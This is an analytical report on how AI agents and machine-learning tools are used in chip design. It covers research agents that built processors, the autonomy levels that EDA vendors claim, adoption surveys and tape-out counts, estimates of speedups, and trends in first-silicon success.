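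The agent also made mistakes that an experienced designer would avoid. It once reasoned that a circuit would get faster if its description had fewer dependent lines of code, as though Verilog ran line by line like ordinary software. The agent eventually corrected such errors using timing reports, but this took extra computing. Verkor concludes that experienced architects will still have to guide systems like this one.

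Some people in the industry objected that the underlying models had probably seen open-source RISC-V processors in training. Krishna and colleagues call the objection "specious", but VerTQ is a better answer to it. VerTQ implements TurboQuant, a method for compressing a language model's working memory, and Verkor knows of no earlier hardware that does so. If there was none, the agent can't have copied a complete design, although it could still have drawn on familiar parts such as multipliers.

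VerTQ is much more complicated than VerCore, with 5,129 arithmetic units, and cost 12 times as much in model usage. Testing the design and getting it to meet its clock speed were the most expensive parts of the work. Verkor's servers could run a full test only on a text of 64 tokens, far shorter than most real conversations, so the test might have missed faults that appear only with longer texts.

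ChipOmni went further through the final checks. Its layout has 224,181 standard cells and passed the tests for timing, manufacturing rules and agreement with the netlist. The agents needed 16 planning sessions, in which they fixed problems in the RTL, the testbench and the layout tools' settings. However, the clock target was easy to meet, because each cycle lasts 40 nanoseconds at 25 megahertz and the slowest path had almost 24 nanoseconds to spare. Wang and colleagues say the chip has not yet gone to a factory and that only tests on silicon can confirm how it performs.

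The extended RISC-V processor ran on an FPGA rather than a custom chip. GPT models or Claude Opus 5.5 planned and reviewed the work, while a Qwen model wrote most of the code. The logged work includes 115 simulations, 40 FPGA layouts and 4 runs on the board. A person proposed the important ideas, such as executing several instructions at once, and the agents worked out the details. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) divided the work similarly, with engineers guiding the debugging and synthesis of a simple 32-bit processor.

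An AI-designed processor was manufactured before any of these projects. In 2023, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose later work is called QiMeng, reported a RISC-V chip that ran Linux about as fast as an Intel 486 from the early 1990s. Their program worked out the chip's logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without a language model or a written specification.

### Finding new logic

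The processors above mostly combine known ideas. ArchAgent, from a group that includes researchers at Berkeley, looks for new ones by searching for better cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory next to the processor, and the replacement policy determines which data to throw out when the cache is full.

ArchAgent builds on Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. According to Tom's Hardware, ArchAgent took two days to find a policy that beat the previous best by 5.3% in instructions per clock cycle on recordings of Google's multi-core workloads. It took 18 days to gain 0.9% on an older single-core benchmark that researchers had studied heavily.

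Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, called this a "first sign of life" for language models designing new logic instead of adjusting existing settings. People still supplied ideas and guided the search, while the model developed the details. The task also suited the method unusually well, since a simulation can score each policy with a single number. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had also proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU, and that the chip's designers had adopted the change.

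Igor Markov, the placement researcher, doubts that such results carry over easily. He told Tom's Hardware that the key question is whether a method that works in five cases works in general, and that a model given no exact definition of the "best" chip could produce anything. He most values more ordinary uses, such as translating engineers' plain-language descriptions of a chip's power wiring into a form that the design tools accept. He says a language model cuts that job from a couple of days to a couple of hours, though an engineer still has to check the result.

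### What the vendors' levels mean

All three big EDA vendors sold or demonstrated agents in 2026. Cadence's ChipStack writes, tests and debugs RTL. Synopsys's AgentEngineer turns a specification into RTL, then writes testbenches for it and debugs the failures. Siemens has separate agents for tasks such as writing RTL, planning tests and debugging, and its Fuse agent coordinates at least nine of the company's tools.

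Cadence and Synopsys rate their agents on scales that run up to Level 5. On Cadence's scale, Level 1 is software that optimises a design, and the next two levels add conversation and complex reasoning. At Level 4, agents carry out a workflow, and at Level 5 they take a design from specification to verification "with minimal human intervention". Synopsys's scale starts with a single agent doing a single step, moves on to groups of agents doing more complex work, and ends with agents that learn and make decisions themselves.

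These levels have no common standard. Cadence and Synopsys grade themselves, and Siemens doesn't use numbered levels. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) reports that Cadence claimed Level 5 at a trade show in June. When asked about the claim, Cadence's Rob Knoth described the demonstration as "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and put most of the company's agent technology at "advanced Level 4". Synopsys said in March that its specification-to-RTL workflow had reached Level 4, and it now claims Level 5 abilities for its agents that work on long tasks. It also says that human engineers "will and must always be in the loop", so even its highest level does not mean designing a chip without people.

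In all of these agents, the language model proposes what to try, and a conventional simulator, proof tool or layout checker tests whether it worked. This is partly because a language model can give different answers to the same question, while these tools apply fixed rules. Factories and design teams also have years of experience with the tools. If the model were also used to approve its own work, a mistake could end up in a chip that costs tens of millions of dollars to correct.

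People still make the main approval decisions because the tools can't determine whether the specification describes what is needed, or whether a design and its tests are based on the same misunderstanding. Youngman and colleagues add that engineers must trace how each decision affected the result before they sign off, and that agents are becoming independent faster than explainable. Agents that work alone also create a security problem because they need access to a company's design files and tools. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically tested ChipOmni's permission limits or its safeguards against unintended actions.

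However, Krishna and colleagues found that human review was the main bottleneck once their agent could handle large tasks. Their only remedy so far is to have designers think through the limits on power, performance and area before the agent starts.

### Why layout is harder than RTL

A simulation of a small block can finish in seconds or minutes, but Knoth says some layout tools run for "days to weeks". An agent that needs 82 attempts would take 82 minutes if each took a minute, but almost three months if each took a day. Yu and colleagues left power, performance and area (PPA) out of HORIZON's reported results and describe slow feedback as a central problem for future agents.

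The agent avoided most of the wait because VerCore is tiny. Its layout measures 70 by 70 micrometres, so more than 160,000 copies would fit on an 800-square-millimetre chip. The agent could therefore try several versions of the processor and complete the layout of each one, which it could not do with a flagship chip.

Layouts are also harder to judge. A test can show whether a queue keeps all 64 requests, but choosing a layout involves tradeoffs. One layout might use 3% less power but miss the clock target on a dozen paths, while another meets the target but takes up 4% more area. To choose between them, an agent has to know what the product needs and which of the failing paths would be easy to fix. Krishna and colleagues saw their agent propose complicated changes to the RTL when a small change to a layout script would have been enough.

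Few research systems attempt the whole design process. Of the 115 that Liu and colleagues surveyed, only ChatEDA's main task was to take a design from RTL to a finished layout. The vendors' layout agents mostly plan and run experiments with existing tools, much as DSO.ai and Cerebrus already do. Cadence's InnoStack, for example, runs many experiments in parallel, from synthesis to late corrections.

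Agents can still do well at layout when the design is small and the goal is a single number. Verkor asked an agent for a circuit that adds decimal numbers at 800 megahertz on an FPGA. The agent wrote scripts to try many combinations of tool settings, learned which helped, and reached 896 megahertz. For larger designs, Youngman and colleagues suggest using fast predictive models to discard poor candidates before the slow tools run, which would give an agent many more attempts in the same time.

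## How many chip projects and firms use AI tools?

Most chip teams now use AI somewhere in their work, but few use it throughout. In a 2026 survey by Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group, 82.8% of participants used AI in verification for more than trials, and 9.0% called it broadly integrated. An analyst estimated in 2025 that just over half of advanced chip designs were made with some use of AI, although his data came from the companies that sell the tools. AI agents are much newer. By autumn 2026 Synopsys reported more than 50 customer engagements for its agents and Cadence more than 100, but only a few customers had said they were putting agents into production.

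### What the 2026 survey measured

Each of the survey's 604 participants described the most important design and verification flow they were working on and chose one answer for how far their team had adopted AI. By the published percentages, about 500 were on teams past the trial stage, including about 54 whose teams had broadly integrated AI across verification. The other 446 or so, 74% of the sample, were between those two stages. That group could include both a team that uses AI to sort every failed test and a team in which one engineer uses it to write scripts.

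The exact wording of the questions is in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Data Atlas* (2026), which only registered members can open. In the public summary, Siemens EDA defines AI broadly, saying it may include established machine-learning methods, optimisation techniques and newer generative systems. "Optimisation techniques" could cover software that doesn't learn, so the share of teams using systems that learn is probably somewhat below 82.8%.

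The sample also mixes two kinds of project. Siemens EDA counts 320 participants who were designing chips for manufacture and 284 who were designing for FPGAs. This matters less than it might seem. Even if every FPGA participant used AI, 216 of the 320 chip designers would have to use it too, or about 68%. And if all 54 of the people with broad integration were chip designers, they would still make up only 17% of that group. (Both sums assume that nobody skipped the question.)

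Other features of the survey probably raise the figure. Engineers were asked to describe their company's flagship project, and a company with ten projects may use AI only on that one. People who work on CPUs, graphics processors and AI accelerators are also especially well represented, and their employers have more money and more reason to try new tools than firms that make simple controllers.

Siemens has improved how it recruits participants. Until 2022 it used industry lists, including the members of its own training site, Verification Academy. Since 2024 a commercial sample provider has recruited participants, who must show relevant experience to qualify, according to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026). In 2026 most questions had a nonresponse rate of 5% or less. With a random sample of this size, the 82.8% would have a margin of error of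 about three percentage points, so the definition and the choice of participants are bigger concerns than the sample size.

Siemens sells AI tools for verification and layout, so it has an interest in the result. It describes the survey as vendor-independent because an outside firm, Wilson, conducts it. Siemens Digital Industries Software explained in its *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (2020) that it wrote the questions and analysed the answers itself, while Wilson carried out the survey. If the two still divide the work that way, Wilson's role protects against a biased choice of participants but not against too broad a definition of AI.

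The 9.0% figure suits Siemens, even though a company that only wanted to advertise AI would be unlikely to publicise it. Siemens advises managers to move from separate AI tools to connected workflows, and it offers a product for this, the Fuse agent, which coordinates other Siemens tools.

No known survey of AI in chip design comes from an organization that doesn't sell design tools. Siemens EDA says general business surveys find a similar gap between using AI and integrating it, but warns that those surveys define AI differently and have different respondents. The 2026 survey is the first in its series with published figures on AI, so it can't show how fast adoption has grown.

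### What teams use AI for, and what holds them back

The most common uses are finding the causes of failures, writing testbenches and tests, and modelling and analysing coverage. Debugging is a natural place to start because a wrong suggestion about the cause wastes some of an engineer's time but doesn't change the chip.

The main barriers to using AI tools are integration with existing tools, data availability and quality, and trust in the results. Integration is hard because each design step feeds the next. Kundojjala and colleagues note that a team that changes its synthesis program must rerun layout, sign-off and the checks against manufacturing rules. Even a good AI tool may cause weeks of work if its output doesn't suit the programs used in later steps.

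Training data for general-purpose models is scarce because companies keep their chip designs secret. In *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection* (Kumar, 2026), a Micron director says that 80% of the data for the company's models comes from inside the company and 20% from public sources. A company that wants similar results needs its own past designs, logs and bug reports in a form that a model can use. It also has to decide where that material may go. Cadence lets customers run its new Maestro models on their own machines and train them further on their own designs. GPT-Synopsys, a model that Synopsys announced in September 2026, will run on computers hosted by OpenAI, and the companies say they won't train it on customers' data.

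Trust in AI tools depends partly on who is blamed for mistakes. A 2026 SemiWiki commentary describes verification engineers who are under pressure to adopt AI faster but remain accountable for every bug they miss. The author used to expect this accountability to keep adoption cautious but is now less sure, because a competitor willing to take more risk might get ahead.

Cost was not among the main barriers in the survey, but that may change as more teams use agents. In Tom's Hardware's *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models* (2026), Cadence's Paul Cunningham says the costs of running agents have "really started to explode". Cadence sells its agents as a subscription with a usage allowance and charges for anything above it. An agent that reruns a design hundreds of times is more likely to exceed an allowance than an assistant that explains a few error messages a day.

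### Where the 50% estimate comes from

The best-known figure for layout comes from Bob O'Donnell, who runs the consulting firm TECHnalysis Research. He wrote in TechSpot in spring 2025 that "just over 50%" of advanced designs, meaning those for 28-nanometre processes and smaller, were believed to be AI-assisted.

O'Donnell did not survey chip companies. He combined the numbers of tape-outs that vendors such as Cadence and Synopsys had disclosed with the vendors' own estimates of how many customers use their AI features. Cadence's *Chip Design Industry Reaches an AI Inflection Point* (2025) adds that the analysis used "estimated quarterly increments" and that the share passed 50% in the first quarter of 2025. The calculation was therefore presumably

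share = AI-assisted tape-outs in the quarter ÷ all tape-outs at 28 nm or below in the quarter

Cadence's published running total for Cerebrus, its AI layout tool, rose from 750 to just over 1,000 in that quarter, so Cadence added about 250 to the numerator. Synopsys and any other vendors would have added more.

O'Donnell does not give the total number of advanced designs taped out that quarter, and the AI-assisted share depends heavily on it. If the vendors together had 400 AI-assisted tape-outs, the share would be 67% of an industry total of 600, 50% of 800, or 40% of 1,000. Outsiders can't tell which total is closest, because no public register of tape-outs exists and chip companies rarely announce them.

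Adding up vendors' counts could also give an estimate that is too high or too low. If a team uses Cerebrus on one block and Synopsys's DSO.ai on another, both vendors can count the same tape-out. But vendors can't count designs made with AI tools that chip companies build for themselves, such as Google's AlphaChip, and they may leave out designs in which AI helped only with verification.

O'Donnell discloses that his firm sells consulting and market research to technology companies. He names no sponsor for the article, and there is no evidence that Cadence paid for it, but the article's tape-out counts, adoption estimates and claimed gains all come from vendors. Cadence then cited the article in its own marketing and called the result a "universal adoption shift", a stronger claim than O'Donnell had made. Even if the estimate is exactly right, almost half of advanced designs in early 2025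 used no AI in the sense he meant.

No update of the estimate is known. The share has probably risen since, because the vendors' counts were growing quickly when he made it.

### A thousand customers or a thousand tape-outs?

Cadence's post says that over 1,000 customers had taped out chips with Cerebrus. That would be a remarkable number of companies, and it is almost certainly a mistake for 1,000 tape-outs. Kundojjala and colleagues collected Cadence's statements over two years, and in their list all the figures are tape-outs:

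| Quarter | Total tape-outs with Cerebrus | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 180 | |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 450 (worked out from the next row) | 270 in six quarters |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 750 | 300 in one quarter |
| First quarter of 2025 | Over 1,000 | Over 250 in one quarter |

If the total was about 1,000 tape-outs, they probably came from fewer than 1,000 customers, because all ten of Cadence's largest digital design customers use Cerebrus, and companies of that size run many projects. For comparison, Cadence's Virtuoso, the leading program for analogue design, has a little over 450 customers.

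The table also shows an odd jump in new Cerebrus tape-outs, from about 45 per quarter until the autumn of 2024 to 300 in a single quarter. Several large customers may have extended Cerebrus from a few projects to all of them, Cadence may have changed what it counts, or customers may have reported a year's projects at once. O'Donnell's threshold depends on this jump, because at the earlier pace Cadence would have contributed about 45 tape-outs in the first quarter of 2025 instead of 250.

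Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026) reports that DSO.ai has passed 100 production tape-outs. The current total could be well above 100, so this figure doesn't show that DSO.ai is less widely used than Cerebrus.

### Why tape-outs are a poor measure of use

A tape-out normally counts as AI-assisted if AI worked on any part of the design. If 60% of designs used AI, but each used it on only one block in twenty, most designs would count as AI-assisted even though AI had worked on only 3% of all blocks (0.60 × 0.05).

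The real share of blocks is unknown and may be far higher than in this example, because once a team has set up an automated search for one block, running it on the next takes much less effort. But customers usually describe results for particular critical blocks, which suggests that many teams start with those.

Tape-outs also outnumber chips, because a project that needs a second manufacturing attempt tapes out again. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), the overwhelming majority of chip designers reported more than one attempt. If chips averaged 2.5 attempts, 1,000 tape-outs would represent 400 chips. The totals are also cumulative, so they would keep rising even if some customers stopped using the tool.

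Cadence and Synopsys could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing usage data. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, EDA vendors track in detail which engineers use which tools, and their customers usually don't. A vendor could report the share of layout runs in which an AI search chose the settings, or the share of blocks whose final layout came from such a search. Either figure would be a far better measure of how deeply AI is used than a higher count of tape-outs.

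### How existing licences spread AI features

AI features could spread quickly because nearly every chip company was already a customer of the firms that added them. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that the electronic design automation (EDA) industry, including ready-made circuit designs, had revenue of about $18 billion in 2025. Synopsys earned $8 billion of that, Cadence $5.3 billion and Siemens $2.2–2.5 billion.

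Some design steps have one dominant supplier. At 7 nanometres and below, Synopsys has about 85% of the market for synthesis, and Siemens has over 85% for checking layouts against manufacturing rules. Synopsys (45–50%) and Cadence (40–45%) split most of the market for simulation. Chip factories often specify which sign-off programs their customers must use, and vendors keep more than 95% of their core-tool customers each year. A start-up with a better AI tool has to persuade these customers to change how they work, whereas Synopsys or Cadence can include an AI tool in a customer's next contract.

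The 50 to 100 largest customers buy multi-year agreements that cover much of a vendor's catalogue. Vendors also increasingly sell tokens, units of computing capacity that any engineer can use on any tool. Customers buy enough tokens for their busiest weeks but use only 60–70% of them on average. An engineer who wants to try an AI search on one block can often use the spare capacity without purchase approval.

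The vendor earns its return later. An AI search runs a design hundreds of times, and Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that AI features can raise a project's token use three to five times. Synopsys told investors in 2024 that contracts with AI tools bring in about 20% more revenue at renewal. Cadence has focused on getting Cerebrus into as many projects as possible before charging more for it.

Customers' willingness to pay the extra 20% is only limited evidence that they find the tools useful. Someone who pays one annual bill for dozens of programs can't easily tell what any of them costs, and switching vendors is so much trouble that many customers will accept a price increase for features they seldom use. This kind of licensing readily leads many teams to use the tools a little, since starting costs them almost nothing.

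### Differences between firms and designs

Large companies have adopted AI most widely. Besides Cadence's ten largest digital customers, MediaTek, Renesas, Samsung and IBM have said they are using or introducing its AI tools for layout. At a trade show in India in September 2026, executives from AMD and Marvell described using AI. Marvell's Navin Bishnoi said it was most valuable in verification, where a mistake can cause delays that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

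Kumar's report from the same event shows how easily a count of AI use in chip design can include other uses of AI by companies in the chip business. Micron's main example was software that finds defects on silicon wafers in its factories, and Wipro's was a set of agents that help engineers learn faster. Neither finding defects nor training staff is chip design, even if Wipro's agents also help with design work.

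Much less is known about start-ups. AheadComputing, a processor start-up, says it used Synopsys's agent from finished RTL to sign-off, but it may not be typical because vendors choose which customers to quote. Smaller companies often still pay for each engineer who uses a program, so they lack the large pool of spare capacity that big customers have. They also have fewer machines for running a search in parallel. Public programmes may help with access. In November 2026, Synopsys agreed to supply design, verification and sign-off software to European start-ups and small firms through a platform funded under the European Chips Act (Synopsys, 2026).

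Start-ups also matter as sellers of AI tools. Cadence's ChipStack agent came from a start-up of that name, which Cadence bought in November 2025. Another start-up, ChipAgents, announced a collaboration with Renesas a year later.

Chinese firms are a large gap in the data. Synopsys's revenue in China fell 22% in its 2025 financial year, excluding Ansys, the simulation company it had just bought. Kundojjala and colleagues attribute the fall to tighter US export restrictions and to local suppliers gaining customers for older manufacturing processes. Synopsys's management said the companies it can't sell to usually turn to local EDA vendors.

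There is no known count of AI-assisted tape-outs for Empyrean or other Chinese EDA companies. If a Shanghai firm designs a 28-nanometre chip with local software, the design belongs in O'Donnell's denominator but can't appear in Cadence's or Synopsys's count, even if AI helped. China still made up 12% of Synopsys's revenue in that year, so many Chinese companies have access to the same AI tools as companies elsewhere, but how many use them is unknown.

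Analogue designers have been slower to automate than digital designers, and both Cerebrus and DSO.ai are tools for digital layout. But vendors have found customers for analogue agents about as quickly as for digital ones. In July 2026 Cadence reported more than 25 engagements for ViraStack, its agent for analogue and custom circuits, and more than 20 for ChipStack, its agent for digital design and verification. If each ViraStack engagement is with a different Virtuoso customer, Cadence has reached about 6% of Virtuoso customers.

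Adoption probably also varies with the manufacturing process. Before sign-off, a team must check five to seven combinations of voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation at 28 nanometres, but more than 20 at 3 nanometres, so teams working at the smaller size have more to gain from an automated search. O'Donnell's 50% could therefore be an average of very different rates. For example, if a fifth of advanced designs were at the smallest sizes and all of those used AI, but only 40% of the rest did, the overall share would be 52%. His estimate excludes designs on processes older than 28 nanometres, which include many sensors, power chips and simple controllers.

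### Agents are still at an early stage

DSO.ai and Cerebrus have been on sale for at least five years, and customers have used them for a combined total of at least 1,100 production tape-outs, assuming no design was counted twice. For agents, the vendors report "engagements", a much vaguer measure.

| Product | What it does | Reported use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys AgentEngineer | Verification, layout, analogue design and other work | Over 50 engagements (September) | General availability planned for the end of the year |
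| All Cadence agents | Several kinds of design work | Over 100 active engagements (October) | Varies by agent |
| Cadence ChipStack | RTL, tests and debugging | Over 20 engagements (July) | Early access since February |
| Cadence InnoStack | Digital layout | No number given | Socionext is deploying it in production |
| GPT-Synopsys | Runs Synopsys's tools directly | No number given | Early trials, no release date |

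Cadence's total comes from its third-quarter results (Cadence, 2026). Neither company defines an engagement, which could be anything from a trial by two engineers on an old design to a paid deployment across a department. Adding the totals also wouldn't give the number of firms, since a large chip company may be testing agents from both vendors, or several from one.

Synopsys's September announcement quotes seven companies on its AI agents, and their accounts vary considerably. Fujitsu reports using an agent to write assertions and routine RTL modules and to clean up existing code. Intel speaks of the "promise" of agents for debugging. Samsung says agents are helping its memory designers but gives no details. Only AheadComputing describes using an agent through most of the layout process, and it doesn't say whether the chip has taped out.

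Socionext's chief operating officer says in a Cadence announcement that the company is putting Cadence's InnoStack into its production design environment. He describes the gains the company expects, which suggests that it had not yet measured them.

As of 1 December 2026, Synopsys was not known to have announced general availability, though its planned date had not quite arrived. The company's most recent release, Synopsys (2026), describes a demonstration of its verification agent with a new language model at an Nvidia conference that week. General availability would mean only that any customer can buy the product. Tom's Hardware proposes a better test, which is whether Synopsys names a customer that uses it in production.

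The vendors' figures also leave out agents that chip companies build themselves. One unnamed customer compared Synopsys's agents with ones it had built from commercial agent software, and Wipro says it has created many agents over the past couple of years. Vendors also don't count engineers who paste error logs into ordinary chatbots, though those engineers can truthfully say in a survey that their team uses AI. Such uncounted use probably explains much of the gap between the 82.8% in the Siemens survey and the modest number of customers for the vendors' agents.

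## Has AI made chip design faster, cheaper or more reliable?

AI has probably made some chip-design tasks much faster, but there is only weak evidence that it has made whole projects faster or cheaper, and industry figures show no gain in reliability. Vendors claim that their agents speed up RTL checking 40- or 50-fold. Yet in the Siemens EDA survey, only 5% of chip designers reported first-silicon success in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. Both can be true because the vendors' claims describe single tasks, while the survey describes whole projects, and most of the design work on chips that were back from the factory by the time of the survey was done before the agents went on sale.

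### What the speed claims measure

Tom's Hardware collected the main claims of 2026 and found that every speed figure comes from a vendor or one of its customers.

| Company | Claimed gain | Task | Compared with | Who measured it | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Over 40 times faster | One round of RTL validation | A typical five-week round | Not stated; the case is Nvidia's | June |
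| Synopsys | Up to 50 times faster, 20% more coverage | Reaching validated RTL | Its own tools without agents | Synopsys | July |
| Synopsys | 2 times faster, up to 5 in select cases | From specification to verified RTL | A team's work over four to six months | Synopsys | March |
| Synopsys | 25–40% less time | Debugging | Not stated | Synopsys, in early evaluations; AMD is evaluating | July |
| Fujitsu | 10–30% more productivity | Writing RTL | Not stated | Fujitsu, in a Synopsys release | September |

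Cadence says its ChipStack agents let each engineer run hundreds of simulations, which cuts a five-week round of verification to less than a day. This comparison seems to count nights and weekends. If the agents take 21 hours, five weeks (840 hours) is 40 times as long, but an engineer who works 40 hours a week would spend only 200 hours on the round, about ten times as long as the agents. Part of the gain comes from working around the clock. Another part may come from running more simulations at once, which requires extra machines and licences.

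Synopsys has published two very different speedup figures for similar work. It claims a two- to fivefold gain for a six-month effort, but at 50 times the speed, that effort would take less than four days. The 50-fold figure probably describes a smaller task or an unusually good case. The claim of "20% more" coverage is also hard to interpret. If a team started at 75%, it could mean 90% or 95%, and we couldn't tell from either number how many more bugs the tests caught.

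Customers' own figures also vary. Fujitsu's gain is small, while the chip company Altera reports about a tenfold reduction in verification effort "in some areas". Vendors choose which customers to quote, so both companies are probably more satisfied than the average user.

Large claims are less common for later design steps. Siemens says an agent made library characterisation more than 10 times faster. This step simulates how each standard cell behaves at different voltages and temperatures, and it suits automation because it repeats the same simulations many times. The chairman of the Chinese vendor Empyrean says an agent cut one layout task from four weeks to one.

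Burke (2026), an analyst at Futurum, is optimistic about these agents in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, but he still lists "audited baselines" for the 50-fold claim among the things to watch for. Futurum sells research and advice to technology companies, so it has little reason to be unusually sceptical.

### From a faster task to a faster project

A faster task shortens a project only by the time that the task used to take. If a task took a share p of the project's time and now runs s times as fast, the whole project runs S times as fast, where

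S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table applies it to three values of p, which are assumptions and not measurements.

| Task's share of project time (assumed) | Task 2 times faster | Task 5 times faster | Task 40 times faster | Task takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.95 | 2.00 |

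Doubling the speed of work that takes up half of a project's time shortens the project more than a 40-fold speedup of work that takes up a fifth. The gap between Cadence's 40-fold figure and Synopsys's 50-fold figure also makes little difference, because a 40-fold speedup already removes almost all of the time a task takes.

Suppose an 18-month project includes three five-week rounds of RTL validation, one after another, which take up 19% of the schedule. If each round shrinks to a day, the team finishes more than three months early and the project runs about 1.23 times as fast. That would be very valuable, but a manager who had read about a 40-fold speed-up might expect much more. To make the project 1.95 times as fast, the agent would have to speed up practically all of verification 40-fold.

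The debugging claim allows a better estimate of the time saved, because survey figures exist for how much time debugging and verification take. SemiWiki reports that debugging takes 47% of verification time, and Siemens EDA puts verification at 49% of the time in projects that design chips for manufacture. Debugging would then take about 23% of project time. Cutting it by 25–40% would save 6–9% of the schedule, or roughly five to seven weeks of an 18-month project.

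For Fujitsu's gain, assume that writing RTL takes 15% of project time. A 10–30% rise in productivity would make the project 1–4% faster.

The formula assumes that tasks follow one another, but chip teams do many of them in parallel. If verification takes 30 weeks and layout takes 26 over the same period, cutting verification to one week saves the verification engineers a lot of work but finishes the project only four weeks sooner, because the layout still takes 26 weeks.

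Agents also create work for engineers, who have to check the results. If a validation round takes one day but checking takes two weeks, the total falls from 35 days to 15, a speedup of 2.3 times instead of 40. This could easily happen, since human review was the main bottleneck at Verkor too.

### AMD's doubled productivity

AMD is the only customer with large gains claimed across the whole design process. In early 2026 the World Economic Forum chose AMD and Synopsys for an awards programme on practical uses of AI. Announcing the award, Synopsys said AMD had roughly doubled productivity in design and verification, cut time to sign-off by 50%, explored 25% more design options and reduced overall design costs by a factor of five.

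Synopsys doesn't say in its announcement how these results were measured, which chips or how many projects they cover, or what AMD compared them with. It quotes the Forum as saying that the approach "doubled the speed for chip design", but this repeats the result without explaining how it was measured.

"Time to sign-off" could mean two things. If AMD counts from the start of the project, its projects now take half as long, which would be the most impressive result in this section. If it counts from when the team freezes the RTL, the saving applies only to layout and the final checks. SemiAnalysis estimates that those steps take 35% of design time, so halving them would make the whole project 1.21 times as fast.

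The cost figure is hard to reconcile with the productivity figure. Doubling productivity halves the engineers' hours per chip. If their pay made up more than 40% of the original cost, the halved pay alone would still exceed a fifth of that cost, even if software and computers became free. The two figures therefore probably describe different activities, or the "overall" costs exclude something.

AMD itself is more cautious. Brian Amick, a senior vice-president, says that Synopsys's tools, "from reinforcement learning to copilot assistance", are reducing design time and raising productivity, but he gives no numbers and describes agents as the next step. In July AMD was still evaluating Synopsys's debugging agent, so most of the reported gain seems to come from older products such as DSO.ai and chat assistants.

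A company of AMD's size would know whether its projects had become much shorter, and its executive publicly backed the announcement. Some gain is therefore likely, but this evidence is not enough to support a twofold gain, let alone a fivefold one.

### Is design cheaper?

Cost depends more on engineers' hours than on calendar time, and verification takes up a larger share of the hours. In the 2024 industry survey, projects had on average about 14 verification engineers and 12 designers at their peak. SemiWiki reports that designers also spend about half their time on verification, so it takes the equivalent of 20 of the 26 people, or 77%. The true share is lower because this count leaves out the layout team.

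On these figures, debugging takes up to 36% of the hours, so cutting debugging time by 25–40% would save up to 9–14% of the total. That is a lot of money for a company with hundreds of engineers, but the company would have to subtract the cost of the agent, the extra simulations it runs, and the time engineers spend reviewing its work.

Vendors have recently begun to advertise lower running costs for the agents themselves. According to EconoTimes' *Synopsys Says Nemotron Model Delivered 11X Token Efficiency in Chip Verification* (2026), Synopsys says a specially trained Nvidia model made a verification workflow 11 times as token-efficient. Siemens claims a 5- to 10-fold cut in token costs for library characterisation. These savings matter to customers who worry about their AI bills, but the figures compare one AI system with another. If running agents made up 2% of a project's cost, using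 an eleventh of the tokens would lower the total by about 1.8%.

AI could save the most money by helping teams avoid a second manufacturing attempt. SemiAnalysis estimates that such an attempt costs $50–100 million for the most advanced chips, so raising the chance of first-silicon success by 10 percentage points would save $5–10 million per chip design on average. So far, the industry's first-silicon success rate has fallen.

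### More failures and late projects

Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group have asked engineers about their projects since 2007. Their results for chips designed for manufacture have become steadily worse:

| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier surveys | About 30% | About two-thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | "Most" |

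The older success rates and the 75% come from Harry Foster, Siemens EDA's chief verification scientist, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The 66% comes from *Part 12*, a Siemens EDA blog post on the 2022 results. The public summary of Siemens EDA's 2026 survey reports only that most projects are behind schedule.

FPGA projects are not doing better. Siemens EDA reports that 98% of the participants who answered for FPGA projects in 2026 had at least one serious bug escape into production. However, bugs in FPGAs cost less to fix, so teams may accept more risk.

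Siemens EDA says the survey switched in 2024 from industry lists to a commercial provider of participants, which makes the long-term trend less certain. The recurring questions kept the same wording, but Siemens EDA warns against comparing exact values from before and after the switch. The new participants include more people responsible for whole systems. An engineer who verifies one block may consider the first chip a success, while a colleague who also deals with firmware and power knows the company had to manufacture it again. The reported success rate could therefore fall even if chips were no worse.

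Siemens EDA's documents disagree about when the survey method changed. The *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says that the 2024 survey still drew on purchased industry lists. The later explanation is more detailed and probably right. If so, only the fall from 24% to 14.4% mixes two methods. If the earlier document is right, only the fall from 14.4% to 5% does. Either way, one of the two large falls happened without a change of method.

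Chance is also unlikely to explain the latest fall, from 14.4% to 5%. In the 2026 survey, the 5% was 16 of the 320 chip designers, and if they were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 3% and 8%. The 2024 survey had 597 participants in all. Even if only 150 of them had designed chips for manufacture, chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop. But some questions in 2024 had an unusually high rate of missing answers, and the public summary doesn't list them.

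### What these figures can say about AI

First-silicon success would be a poor test of the most widely used AI tools even if the survey were perfect. Cerebrus and DSO.ai don't look for functional bugs, so they are unlikely to prevent many of the failures that require another manufacturing run.

The agents that do look for bugs are too new to have affected the survey results much. Cadence opened early access to ChipStack in February 2026, and Siemens EDA published the survey in September. Manufacturing a chip takes two or three months after tape-out, so few designs verified with an agent's help could have come back in time for engineers to report on them.

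A second manufacturing attempt isn't always a sign of failure, either. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four attempts. A company designing an AI accelerator for its own data centres may prefer to get a first chip early, test its software on it, and fix the problems in the next version. That project wouldn't count as a first-silicon success in the survey, even though it went as planned.

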